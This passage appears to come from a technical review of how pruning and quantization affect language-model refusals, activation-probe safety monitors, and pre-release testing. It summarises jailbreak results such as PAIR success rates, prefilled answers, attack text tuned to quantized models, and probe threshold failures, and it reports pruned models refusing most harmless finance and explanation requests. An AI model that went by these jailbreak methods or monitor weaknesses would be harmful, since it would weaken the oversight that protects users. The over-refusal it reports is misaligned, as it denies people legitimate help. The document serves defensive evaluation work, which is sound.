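### Producing harm and recognising it

Removing far fewer weights can greatly reduce harmful answers. Orgad and colleagues used 412 harmful answers from a jailbroken copy of each model to score its weights, then removed 0.0005–0.001% of them, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion. Removing random weights of similar size from the same matrices had almost no effect. Removing weights chosen using one kind of harm, such as malware, also reduced other kinds, such as hate speech, so different kinds of harmful answer seem to depend on some of the same weights.

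The group then tested whether a model could lose the ability to produce harmful content and still recognise it. They supplied the first words of each answer, which usually prevents a refusal. Pruning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reduced the average harmfulness of its answers from 0.55 to 0.04 on StrongREJECT, a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how specific and useful a harmful answer is. The pruned model still labelled every harmful request as harmful, and the quality of its explanations of why fell only from 4.6 to 4.2 out of 5.

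However, the pruned Llama model also labelled 32% of harmless requests as harmful, up from 2%. When the researchers didn't supply the first words of its answer, it refused every request to explain why something was harmful, up from half before pruning. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, these refusals rose from 1% to 99%. When asked only whether a request was harmful, the pruned Llama model refused to answer 18% of the time and the pruned Qwen model 91%. The pruned models kept much of their understanding of harm, but an operator would need a way around the refusals to moderate content with the Qwen model or to get explanations from either one.

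Standard benchmarks showed little of this damage. Llama's accuracy on trivia questions fell from 68% to 64%, and its perplexity rose from 6.8 to 7.1. But its refusal rate on harmless questions about personal finance and investing rose from 2.3% to 70.1%. The Qwen model rarely refused such questions, but it apologised in 73% of its answers before helping.

How well pruning can separate harmful answers from general ability also depends on the model's size and training. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the two were inseparable at 1.5 billion weights, and separating them at 7 billion had a significant drawback. Separation worked best at 14 and 32 billion. This is a problem for developers who compress models for phones, since they often start with small ones. The separation was also clearer in models with safety training than in their base versions.

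Researchers don't agree on where in a model harmful answers come from. Orgad and colleagues could disable refusals by pruning five to seven consecutive layers, but restricting the pruning to any one quarter of a model never reproduced their full cut's effect on harmful answers. *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (2026) reports that a few neurons in the final layer control whether the model gives a harmful answer or refuses. Both could be right, because the neurons that control whether a model answers may differ from the weights that help produce the answer. But a developer can't assume that pruning one layer will be enough.

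### Bad behaviour after narrow training

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Orgad and colleagues tried to prevent this by pruning the model before fine-tuning. They used three kinds of harmful training data: bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports.

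For each kind, they fine-tuned a copy of the model on 5,000 examples and had it answer 1,000 further prompts. They found the weights in the original model that contributed most to those answers, removed those weights, and then fine-tuned the pruned model on the same 5,000 examples. A judge model counted an answer as emergent misalignment only if it was coherent, clearly misaligned and unrelated to the subject of the training data.

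Pruning reduced emergent misalignment for all three kinds of data, and removing weights found using one kind often worked for another. Removing random weights didn't work, and neither did removing the weights behind ordinary harmful answers, so emergent misalignment appears to have a different cause from ordinary harmful answers. The pruned models still learned the bad advice itself. Developers can leave out data they know are bad, so the method would be most useful if removing weights found using known bad data also protected against bad data nobody had noticed. The transfer between subjects gives some reason to hope it would.

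### Cost compared with fine-tuning and steering

None of these cuts makes a model noticeably smaller or faster. At 16 bits each, 80,000 weights take up 160 kilobytes of a 16-gigabyte model. Deleting 100 neurons from OPT-125M, with all their connections, removes about 0.1% of its weights. In Si and colleagues' speed test, Mistral-7B took 35.0 milliseconds before beam pruning and 34.9 after. The memory use they report is for making the cut, not for running the pruned model. The possible benefit of these methods is therefore correcting a model with little computation, so they should be compared with other correction methods.

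Pruning mainly saves memory compared with fine-tuning. Greedy pruning of Mistral-7B took under 8 minutes and used 18 gigabytes, while beam pruning took 41 minutes and used the same memory. Circuit breakers, one of the paper's fine-tuning baselines, trains the model to produce meaningless output on harmful requests. It took 20 minutes and used 36 gigabytes, although another table lists 18 gigabytes. On Mistral-Small, beam pruning took 4.6 hours and circuit breakers took 34 minutes.

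The comparison favours pruning more than it should. Si and colleagues chose what to prune using each model's own unsafe answers but ran DPO on general preference data. Circuit breakers hardly changed the unsafe rates of the two larger models, which suggests this baseline needed better settings. Fine-tuning can work well when the data suit the model, as in Q-resafe, which used the original model's own answers. Hatefi and colleagues also claim that pruning has an advantage over fine-tuning, but they didn't measure it.

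Steering adds almost no computation. Adding a vector to Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream takes 4,096 additions per token, while the model itself takes roughly 8 billion multiplications. An operator can also change the vector's strength or switch it off for particular requests, which isn't possible with a pruned weight. But anyone who runs the model with different software can leave the vector out, whereas a pruned weight stays at zero in every copy of the file. Steering can also cause severe over-refusal, as Joad and colleagues found when they added refusal directions to Gemma-2-9B.

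Neither Hatefi et al. nor Si et al. compared pruning with steering. A fair test would adjust the strength of pruning, fine-tuning and steering until the resulting models refused the same share of harmless requests, and then compare how many harmful requests each model answered.

### Whether the behaviour is gone

A model that refuses more often may still be able to write the harmful answer, and jailbreaks provide an initial test of this. After beam pruning, Mistral-7B gave unsafe answers to only 1.17% of direct requests. But PAIR, an attack in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the request, still succeeded 21.8% of the time, down from 54.0% before pruning.

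A better test is to disable refusals and see what the model writes. Orgad and colleagues did this by pruning the weights behind refusals and supplying the first words of a harmful answer. The table gives the average StrongREJECT score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct under this and other attacks.

| Attack | Original | Pruned |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial suffix | 0.281 | 0.002 |
| Role-play instruction, ten languages | 0.238 | 0.001 |
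| Fine-tuning on harmless data | 0.300 | 0.036 |
| 256 invented examples of compliance | 0.425 | 0.239 |
| Refusals disabled, first words supplied | 0.67 | 0.35 |

Pruning almost completely stopped the first two attacks, but about half of the harmfulness remained when the model couldn't refuse. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct still scored 0.46 in the same test. On requests from AdvBench, the collection used to choose the weights to remove, pruning could reduce Llama's score by 82% while lowering trivia accuracy by at most 5 points. Some of the effect therefore seems specific to those requests.

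In Mistral-7B-Instruct, pruning seems to have done little except strengthen refusals. With the same limit on lost accuracy, it reduced harmfulness by 65.5% when the model could still refuse, but by only 12.2% when the researchers disabled refusals. This fits the sharp rise in refusals that Si and colleagues observed, but they used an earlier version of the model and a different pruning method, so the result may not apply exactly to theirs.

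Retraining a pruned model tests whether it still contains the harmful knowledge. Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned their pruned models on 30 harmful examples, which restored much of the ability to produce harmful answers. Thirty examples can't teach a model much about malware or poisons, so most of the knowledge must have survived the pruning. The recovery was incomplete, since more of the answers looked harmful but contained nothing usable. A stricter test would also fine-tune a similar model, never trained on the harmful material, on the same examples. If the pruned model relearned no faster than that model learned, the knowledge would probably be gone.

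How much protection pruning gives depends on who controls the weights. Users of a hosted model usually can't disable its refusals or retrain it on harmful examples, so pruning is useful even if it only makes harmful behaviour harder to trigger. If the weights are public, an attacker can do both, or download the original, unpruned model.

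## Safety monitors that read activations

Models sometimes fail to refuse harmful requests, and pruning doesn't reliably remove their ability to write harmful answers, so operators often run a monitor as well. The usual monitor is a second language model that reads every exchange. A probe can do much of the same monitoring with far less computation, because it reuses activations that the main model has already computed. But developers train each probe on one model's activations, and compression changes those activations, so the probe can fail even if the compressed model behaves exactly as the original did.

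### What a probe costs

A linear probe turns an activation h into a score:

score = w · h + b

A linear probe computes a score by multiplying each activation by a learned weight and adding the results to a learned constant. The monitor flags an exchange if the score passes a threshold. With 4,096 activations, the probe needs about 4,096 multiplications per token. A separate classifier with a billion weights needs about a billion, or 244,000 times as many, and takes up 2 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits.

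Some probes read every layer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that such a probe on a 27-billion-weight model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion weights. Even reading every layer, the probe needs about 21,000 times fewer operations.

Nobody has to understand what the direction w represents. Interpretability research mainly contributed the discovery that such a simple readout often works.

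### Anthropic's probe and classifier

Anthropic first used separate language models to check Claude's inputs and outputs. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), these checks increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised its refusal rate on a sample of 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points.

In the newer system, a probe checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. Training the probe was difficult because the labels apply to whole exchanges, and a harmful exchange can begin harmlessly. Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens and focused the training on the places where its scores for harm were highest.

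On about 7,000 exchanges from human testers, the probe alone did almost as well as the Haiku classifier when both flagged 0.1% of ordinary conversations, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The table compares whole systems. Cost is relative to the first row, and a serious failure is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five test questions.

| System | Cost | Real traffic refused | Serious failures per 1,000 test queries |
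|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

The compute saving between the last two rows can be reconstructed from the share of traffic that reaches the larger classifier. If that classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the small one uses about a third of a unit and passes on about 10% of the traffic to it, for a total of 0.43. The probe uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5%, for a total of 0.055, or about an eighth as much. The paper's headline figure of 40 compares the probe system with the second row, and part of that saving comes from a newer classifier and faster software.

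The evidence for better detection is weaker. The probe system had one serious failure in about 198,000 queries, and the system before it had five in 569,000, so the difference could easily be chance. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe system ran alongside the model without blocking anything. It would have refused slightly more of the traffic than the two systems before it.

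### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Google has since drawn on this work to deploy misuse probes in Gemini, but the figures below come from experiments on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The chosen probe scores windows of ten tokens and uses the highest score. The simple probe averages over the whole prompt. The last column shows results for a language model used to detect the same requests.

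| | Simple probe | Chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary short requests | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms, harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| False alarms, ordinary long prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Missed, short harmful requests | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed, harmful requests in long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed, harmful conversations of several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |

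The simple probe failed on long prompts because a short harmful request hardly affects an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. The chosen probe avoided this problem even though the group trained it without long prompts. Training an older type of probe on long prompts also worked, but took 22 times as much compute.

Even the better probe raises too many false alarms to block requests by itself. If 100 in a million requests were harmful, then at the rates for short requests, the probe would catch about 91 of them and flag about 7,000 harmless ones. Only about 1.3% of the flagged requests would be harmful.

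For this reason, Kramár and colleagues also tested a cascade. It uses the probe's classification when the score is very high or very low, and sends uncertain cases to a language model. The probe alone cost over 10,000 times less than a language model. A cascade of the probe and Flash had a lower overall error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error overlap.

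### When the threshold no longer fits

If compression changes an activation from h to h + δ, the probe's score changes by w · δ. If the score shifts by a similar amount on every prompt, harmful prompts still score above harmless ones, but the old threshold is in the wrong place.

Suppose a monitor's scores average 0 on harmless prompts and 4 on harmful ones, and both sets are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of the harmless prompts and 95% of the harmful ones. If compression lowers every score by 1, the monitor flags only 75% of the harmful prompts. If compression raises every score by 1, the monitor flags about 9% of the harmless prompts. In a cascade, those false alarms also send more traffic to the more compute-intensive classifier.

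The usual summary score, AUROC, can't detect this problem. It is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change it. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) kept probes and their thresholds fixed while replacing the underlying model with a newer version. Across 18 comparisons, AUROC never changed by more than 0.006, but the false alarm rate at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%. In the comparison where the rate fell by more than half, the share of harmful prompts caught also dropped, from 74% to 37%.

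Those updates were new releases or further training, not compression. Quantization seems to affect probes much less. Duan's *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) tested fixed probes for four properties, including harmfulness and private information, on seven combinations of model and quantization format. AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of 840 tests and never ended below 0.70. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found a more noticeable drop in Qwen2.5-3B at 4 bits, mostly in one layer.

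Retraining damaged the monitors far more than compression did. After light fine-tuning, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43–54% of Duan's tests. A developer who briefly retrains a compressed model to restore its refusals could therefore harm the monitor more than the compression did. Duan's results also provide little evidence about thresholds, because AUROC doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. Duan didn't test pruning.

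Shire and Kim cite another group's submission in which a probe with a fixed threshold flagged fewer prompts after 2:4 pruning. The group also found that a probe can keep its AUROC even when the compressed model no longer refuses. This fits Kadadekar's finding that internal measurements failed to predict lost refusals.

### Reusing sparse autoencoders after pruning

Monitors can also read SAE features instead of raw activations, and developers would rather reuse the original model's SAEs after compression than train new ones. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, found that SAEs trained on the original model worked only slightly worse on the compressed model than new SAEs did. Pruning the original SAE worked about as well as training a new one.

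*How Pruning Reshapes Features* measured how much of the variation in a model's activations an SAE trained before pruning fails to reconstruct. For Gemma 3 1B, this was 1.1% before pruning, 2.4% after Wanda removed half the weights and 7.7% after magnitude pruning did. The paper concludes that old SAEs remain usable on models that Wanda has pruned by up to 50%. But at 50%, the model's perplexity had risen from 64 to 34,020. The SAE was accurately reconstructing the activations of a model that no longer worked, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that the SAE's features still mean the same thing.

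The paper's result on rare features also needs to be interpreted with caution. The paper compares the original model's features with those of new SAEs trained on the pruned models. In Llama 3.2 1B, pruned to 50% sparsity with Wanda, 91% of the rarest fifth of features had a match, compared with 23% of the most frequent fifth.

However, the matched SAEs appear to have started training from the same random values. When two SAEs started from different values, only 1–4% of their features matched, even on the same model. Rare features receive fewer updates during training, so they may match only because they stay close to their starting values. Even in the broken Gemma 3 model, 65% of the rarest features counted as surviving. Training an SAE from the same starting values on a model with random weights would show how much of the match comes from those values. Features that survived were also no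 more important to the model's output than those that didn't.

*When Pruning Meets Interpretability* kept the old SAEs fixed and offers an explanation of what preserves them. The damage should depend on how far pruning moves the activations:

ε² = average of ‖ΔW · x‖²

Here ΔW is the change in a layer's weights and x is its input. SparseGPT takes x into account the most and magnitude pruning ignores it, which would explain why the paper ranks SparseGPT first and magnitude pruning last. But Wanda beat SparseGPT on eight of nine measures in the paper's results for Gemma-2-2B.

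Average scores did not show some of the damage. In the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B, magnitude pruning at 50% sparsity lowered a reconstruction-based score only from 0.989 to 0.964. Another test measures whether switching off chosen features still removes an unwanted association, such as one between gender and profession. That score fell from 0.30 to 0.13 with magnitude pruning and to 0.24 with Wanda. A monitor only needs features to respond to the right inputs, and they did so almost as well after pruning with Wanda. But the paper tested this with features for the first letters of words, and the result may not hold for features that detect harmful requests. The middle layers were also the most sensitive to pruning, and probes like those for Gemini read a layer from the middle of the model.

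### Whether the compressed model still recognises danger

*Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) proposes a check that needs neither a trained probe nor a written answer. It translates each layer's activations at the end of the prompt into the 100 tokens that the model seems most likely to write next, then counts how many are on a fixed list of words about refusal, risk and illegality. The recognition score is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request produces more of these words than a randomly chosen harmless request with alarming wording, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

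They tested six models on 313 harmful and 320 harmless requests. Quantizing to 8 bits changed the recognition score by at most 0.011. The table shows the results at 16 and 4 bits, along with the share of answers to harmful requests that a separate grader judged harmful.

| Model | Recognition, 16-bit → 4-bit | Harmful answers, 16-bit → 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.975 → 0.975 | 2.2% → 2.2% |
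| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 → 0.973 | 6.7% → 5.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.973 → 0.969 | 4.8% → 4.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 → 0.854 | 20.4% → 18.8% |
| Qwen3-4B with extra safety training | 0.976 → 0.979 | 34.5% → 32.9% |
| Qwen3-4B with its refusal direction removed | 0.593 → 0.679 | 90.4% → 87.5% |

The score clearly identifies the model whose refusal direction was removed, but there is little evidence that it can detect damage from compression. Recognition fell noticeably only in Qwen3-1.7B, which gave slightly fewer harmful answers afterwards. A second measure, which also counts words that suggest willingness to comply, worsened in three Qwen models at 4 bits, but none of them gave harmful answers more often. The paper nevertheless calls growing compliance the main vulnerability of quantized models.

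The check might still give early warning of a weakness that these requests didn't expose. But none of the six models became more harmful at 4 bits, so the study couldn't show whether the check would detect such an increase. A better test would use models that lost many refusals, such as the AWQ and GPTQ versions of Llama-3.2-1B. Prosvirnin and colleagues present the method as a screen to run before behavioural tests, and they don't propose a passing score.

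### Resetting and retraining a monitor

Developers should check each monitor after all other changes to the model, including any retraining to restore refusals. They can run the same labelled prompts through the original and compressed models, then compare false alarms and detections at the old threshold. They should also compare the verdicts prompt by prompt. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), which studied much smaller numerical changes, found that overall accuracy understated the number of changed verdicts by a factor of two to nine.

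Next, the developer sets the threshold. To allow 1% false alarms, they score 1,000 harmless prompts with the compressed model and set the threshold near the tenth-highest score. In nine of Shire and Kim's comparisons, this brought average false alarms back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target. The prompts should resemble the traffic that the monitor will screen. A stricter target requires more prompts, so at 0.05% a developer would need 20,000 to have ten above the threshold.

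Resetting the threshold doesn't help if the probe no longer separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, so the developer has to measure detection again at the new threshold and repair the probe if detection has fallen. Duan fitted a map from the updated model's activations to the original's, using both models' activations on the same unlabelled prompts. This repaired all 111 damaged cases, though a case counted as repaired if it recovered half of its lost AUROC or if its AUROC rose above 0.70. When Shire and Kim tried similar maps, the false-alarm rate often remained far from the target, so the developer needs to reset the threshold after this repair too.

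Retraining the probe is simpler if the developer still has the labelled prompts. The developer runs them through the compressed model once and fits w and b again. In a sample of 42 of Duan's cases, retrained probes typically recovered 98% of the lost performance.

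## Deciding whether a compressed model can be released

After compressing a model, repairing its refusals and resetting its monitors, a developer still has to decide whether the result is close enough to the original to release. They can decide this by comparing the two models directly, as long as they set the criteria for passing before seeing any results. A quality score isn't enough, and neither is the refusal rate alone, because the rate can stay the same even when many answers change.

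### The order of the tests

1. Fix the exact file and serving settings that users will get.
2. List the safety behaviours that the product relies on.
3. For each behaviour, choose the test prompts and the largest acceptable loss.
4. Run the original and the compressed model on the same prompts.
5. Read the answers that changed.
6. Retest every monitor on the compressed model.
7. Record the result, with everything someone would need to repeat the test.
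8. Repeat the test after any further change.

The serving settings can matter as much as the weights. Qwen-2.5-7B, for example, lost refusals when it ran with an 8-bit key-value cache. The developer should also fix the cache format, any eviction policy, the serving software, the prompt format, the system prompt and the sampling method before testing. Some products have further safeguards outside the weights. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), the company adds a fixed reminder of its safety policy to the system prompt and filters users' inputs, so a test of the weights alone wouldn't measure the product that people use. A model can also contain deliberately planted behaviour that appears only after compression, so the developer has to test the version that will ship.

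The original and compressed models should run in the same software if possible. Otherwise a difference in prompt formatting can look like damage from compression, which may have happened with Llama-3.2-1B in Kadadekar's study. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government AI institutes, treats debugging as a normal part of evaluation. Evaluators should check unexpected improvements for bugs as carefully as unexpected losses.

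Many developers check quality first and then reduce or postpone safety testing for the models that pass. Kadadekar recommends running both quality and safety tests on every version, because the hidden-danger cases pass the quality check. The refusal-template screen can help developers decide which versions to test first, but a low score doesn't show that a version is safe. After all the safety tests and a check of the labels, Kadadekar rejected 14 of the 45 compressed versions, including 9 of the 11 made with AWQ or GPTQ.

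Retesting the monitors matters because small losses in two safeguards multiply. Suppose the original answers 4% of harmful requests and the monitor misses 5% of those, so 0.2% get through. If the compressed model answers 6% and the monitor now misses 25%, then 1.5% get through, over seven times as many. (This assumes that the monitor is no better or worse on the requests that the model fails to refuse.)

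The record should identify the file by a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. It should also give the number of bits, the software versions, the prompts, the judge and the counts behind each percentage. *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, an article in Tech Policy Press, recommends recording the precision and configuration of the model that evaluators tested. Without these details, nobody can tell later whether a result still applies, because a new system prompt, a software update or retraining can make it out of date.

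### A worked example

Suppose a developer gives the same 500 harmful requests to the original model and the compressed model, and will accept a drop in the refusal rate of at most 3 percentage points. The original refuses 480 and the compressed model refuses 470.

| | Compressed model refuses | Compressed model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original refuses | 462 | 18 |
| Original answers | 8 | 12 |

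With L = 18 refusals lost and G = 8 gained, the refusal rate changes by (G − L)/n = −10/500, or −2.0 points. That is within the tolerance, but another 500 requests would give a slightly different figure. The standard error measures how much it would typically vary:

√(L + G − (G − L)²/n) / n = √(26 − 0.2) / 500 ≈ 1.02 points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about −4.0 to 0.0 points. A loss of 4 points is still plausible, so the compressed model does not meet the tolerance of 3. But the test doesn't prove that the loss exceeds 3 points. The developer can repair the model or collect more evidence. If the proportions stayed the same, about 2,000 requests would bring the lower end of the interval up to −3.

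Using the same requests for both models makes the test more precise. If the developer had used a different set of 500 requests for each model and found the same two refusal rates, the interval would have run from about −4.7 to 0.7.

A common mistake is to approve a model because a test found no statistically significant difference. If a smaller test of 50 requests found two lost refusals and one gained, the change would again be −2 points, but the interval would run from roughly −9 to 5. The difference isn't significant, yet the refusal rate might have fallen by 9 points. Using a smaller test makes approval easier under this rule but harder under the tolerance rule. Kadadekar's own cutoffs are practical ones, and Kadadekar recommends a formal equivalence test for certifying that two versions behave alike. At the usual 5% error rate, such a test uses a 90% interval. In the 500-request example,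 this runs from −3.7 to −0.3, so the model would still fail.

The refusal rate also understates how much changed. The original and compressed models made different decisions on 26 requests, or 5.2%, and the number of harmful answers rose from 20 to 30. The developer can run the original twice to judge whether 5.2% is a lot. If the product samples its answers at random and the original's decisions differ on 4% of requests between runs, compression has probably added little to the difference.

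Next, someone should read all 26 pairs of answers, which takes perhaps an hour. If the lost refusals concern weapons and the gained ones concern mild insults, the model is more dangerous than the 2-point change suggests. If most of the "lost refusals" are still refusals but worded unusually, the model may be fine.

### Setting the tolerance

A tolerance is easier to choose when it is expressed as a number of harmful answers. If a service receives 10,000 harmful requests a month, a tolerance of 3 percentage points allows it to answer up to 300 more of them. That might be acceptable for requests to write insults but not for requests about explosives, so the more serious categories need their own, stricter limits. Published safety frameworks may not include such limits. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), frameworks from five large developers "sometimes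 lack quantitative thresholds".

The developer also needs an absolute limit, because comparing the compressed model with the original detects only what compression made worse. If the original refuses only 10% of harmful requests, as Llama-3.1-8B did when told to use tools, a compressed version could answer every harmful request and its refusal rate would fall by only 10 percentage points.

For severe failures, the limit may be zero, but a test without failures doesn't show that the true rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in 100 independent prompts is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. This chance is still 5% when p is 2.95%, so 100 prompts without a failure can't rule out a rate of nearly 3% at 95% confidence. For n prompts without a failure, the upper bound at that confidence is about 3/n, so ruling out a rate above one in a thousand takes about 3,000 prompts. The bound is weaker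 for each category within a test, because each has fewer prompts. If 500 prompts are split evenly across ten categories and none produces a failure, the rate in any one category could still be almost 6%.

Requiring a pass on every behaviour makes a wrong rejection more likely, though not a wrong approval. If a sound model has a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it passes all ten only 35% of the time. Larger test sets are a better remedy than looser tolerances, because they narrow the confidence intervals without allowing greater losses.

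### Choosing the prompts

The test needs plainly worded harmful requests, jailbreaks and harmless requests that look dangerous. *RISA* (2026), a study of how to adjust refusals, used 200 prompts from each of four public collections. HarmBench and Do-Not-Answer contain requests that a model should refuse, while OR-Bench and XSTest help to measure over-refusal. The study counted a response to a harmless request as a success only if it was helpful, so polite evasions counted as failures.

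Public collections of prompts differ from what users send. In tests by Agnihotri and colleagues, quantizing Qwen3-4B to INT4 lowered its success on ordinary requests from real users from 66.0% to 57.7%, but its score on carefully written, explicit instructions fell by only one point. Developers with an existing product can sample its traffic, subject to privacy rules. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* system card includes a benchmark of prompts chosen to represent real use.

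Tests in English can miss losses in other languages. In *UniComp*, 4-bit GPTQ left Llama-3.1-8B's score at 61.4% on MMLU, an English knowledge test, but lowered its score on a multilingual version from 56.0% to 49.3%. These tests measure knowledge, but Al Hakim and colleagues also found larger safety losses in Korean and Arabic than in English. The developer should test refusals in each language the product supports, preferably with prompts written by native speakers, because a jailbreak may stop working when translated.

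Long conversations need their own tests, because a model may refuse a direct request but comply after several turns. In its simulated conversations about mental health, OpenAI checks every reply, not just the last, and reports the share that comply with its policy. This share can be high even when many conversations contain a violation. If 1% of replies break the policy independently of one another, about 18% of conversations with 20 replies contain at least one violation. The developer should therefore also report the share of conversations that contain a violation. Long tests can also show whether a model with a compressed cache has lost the operator's restrictions by the time a user makes a harmful request.

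If the model can use tools, the test should include them. It should also cover indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document the model reads. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) lists this among the risks that set AI apart from other software. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports separate tests for jailbreaks and prompt injection, which is sensible because a model can resist one but not the other.

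Compression can also remove abilities that are rarely needed but that some users depend on, such as reading a very long contract or recognising a dangerous combination of medicines. Losing them would hardly change an average score over common tasks. Only the developer knows which of these abilities the product relies on, so those abilities belong on the list in step 2, each with its own prompts.

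To check for bias, the developer should compare each demographic group's results before and after compression, instead of comparing groups with one another. Models refuse toxic prompts more often, so if a test set has more toxic prompts about one group, that group's refusal rate will be higher even if the model treats all groups alike. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) corrects for this when comparing groups. If the developer uses the same prompts before and after compression, the share of toxic prompts can't explain a change in a group's results.

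### Why calibration prompts can't be reused

The developer needs to test the compressed model on prompts that were not used to calibrate the compression, find the refusal weights or retrain the model. The method has already been fitted to the prompts used in those steps, so the model will probably do better on them than on new ones. Agnihotri and colleagues searched for added text that would jailbreak only the INT4 version of Qwen3-4B. With that text, the INT4 version complied more often than the original by 25 percentage points on the 24 requests used in the search, and by 13.6 points on 426 new requests. Chance may explain part of the gap between these results, because the search used only 24 requests.

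*Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) uses half of its harmful prompts to compute steering directions and the other half to measure refusals. A random split like this keeps the exact prompts apart, but both halves still share style and topics. Holding back a whole collection of prompts or a whole type of harm is a stricter test.

Test results also become less reliable when a developer uses the same prompts to choose between versions. Suppose ten compressed versions all lose more than the tolerance, and the test wrongly passes each one 2.5% of the time. If the errors are independent, there is a 22% chance that at least one passes. The developer should choose a version using one set of prompts and decide whether to release it using another.

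### Checking the judge

People can't label thousands of answers for every release, so most developers use a language model as a judge. Even an accurate judge makes enough mistakes to matter when few answers change. The judge in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) agreed with the correct label on 118 of 120 test answers. If its errors on the two answers in a pair were independent, that error rate would make about 16 of 500 pairs appear to change even if both models made identical decisions. In the worked example, only 26 pairs changed. Such random errors tend to cancel in the refusal rate, but they increase the number of pairs that appear to change and widen the interval.

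A list of refusal phrases is worse, because its errors depend on the model. For one 4-bit version of Mistral-7B, Kadadekar's phrase list and judge model gave refusal rates 65 percentage points apart. When Agnihotri and colleagues added their attack text, the quantized Qwen3-4B complied with 80% of requests according to a phrase list and 46% according to a judge. The attack mainly made the model open with words such as "Sure", and the rest of the response was often harmless.

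A second judge shows where the labels are uncertain. In Kadadekar's study, two judge models agreed on 98% of answers about stereotypes and 91% of answers to plain harmful requests, but only 74% of TruthfulQA answers. A small change in truthfulness therefore needs more human checking than a small change in bias. *RISA* averages the rates from two judges, which gives a steadier figure but doesn't show which answers they disagree on. It is more useful to have people check those answers. The two judges may also make the same mistake, such as accepting harmful instructions because they come with a warning, so people should check a random sample of the agreed answers too.

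*UniComp* compared two automated judges with human labels on 200 answers. GPT-4o matched the labels 97% of the time, and a smaller classifier trained to spot harmful answers matched them 91% of the time. The sample for such a check should include answers from the compressed model, since repetitive or broken text can mislead a judge that works well on fluent answers. The labellers shouldn't know which model wrote each answer.

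### What developers report testing

Developers of the most capable models usually describe their safety tests in system cards or model cards, but these tests aren't always of the exact model that users get. xAI evaluated Grok 4 Fast "on a near-final release checkpoint" (a checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights). OpenAI warned in *Scope of testing*, a section of the card for its older model o1, that "exact performance numbers for the model used in production may vary slightly". It gave system updates, the final parameters and the system prompt as possible reasons. For GPT-5 Thinking, outside assessors received early checkpoints and the final launch candidates, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025).

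According to 4o4 AI's blog post *GPT-5.5 System Card*, OpenAI also treated GPT-5.5's safety results as "strong proxies" for those of GPT-5.5 Pro, which runs the same underlying model with more parallel computation. This may be reasonable when the weights are identical, although testing Pro directly would be better. It would be a poor assumption for a quantized version, given how many refusals some of Kadadekar's models lost.

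Some cards distinguish between versions. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes two modes of deployment, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists addenda to earlier cards for updated models. But none of the statements above gives the number of bits used for the tested or the served weights, so they don't show whether the two match. One sentence in each card could settle this by stating whether the company tested the same weights, at the same precision, that it serves to users.

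### What the EU rules require

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These providers have to assess and reduce the risks throughout the model's life. When a provider develops a model "through techniques such as distillation, quantisation, or merging of model weights", the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat the result as part of the same model's lifecycle, not as a new model. The duty to assess risk therefore continues after quantization. The guidelines are the Commission's non-binding interpretation of the Act, and they don't explicitly require a separate test of the quantized version.

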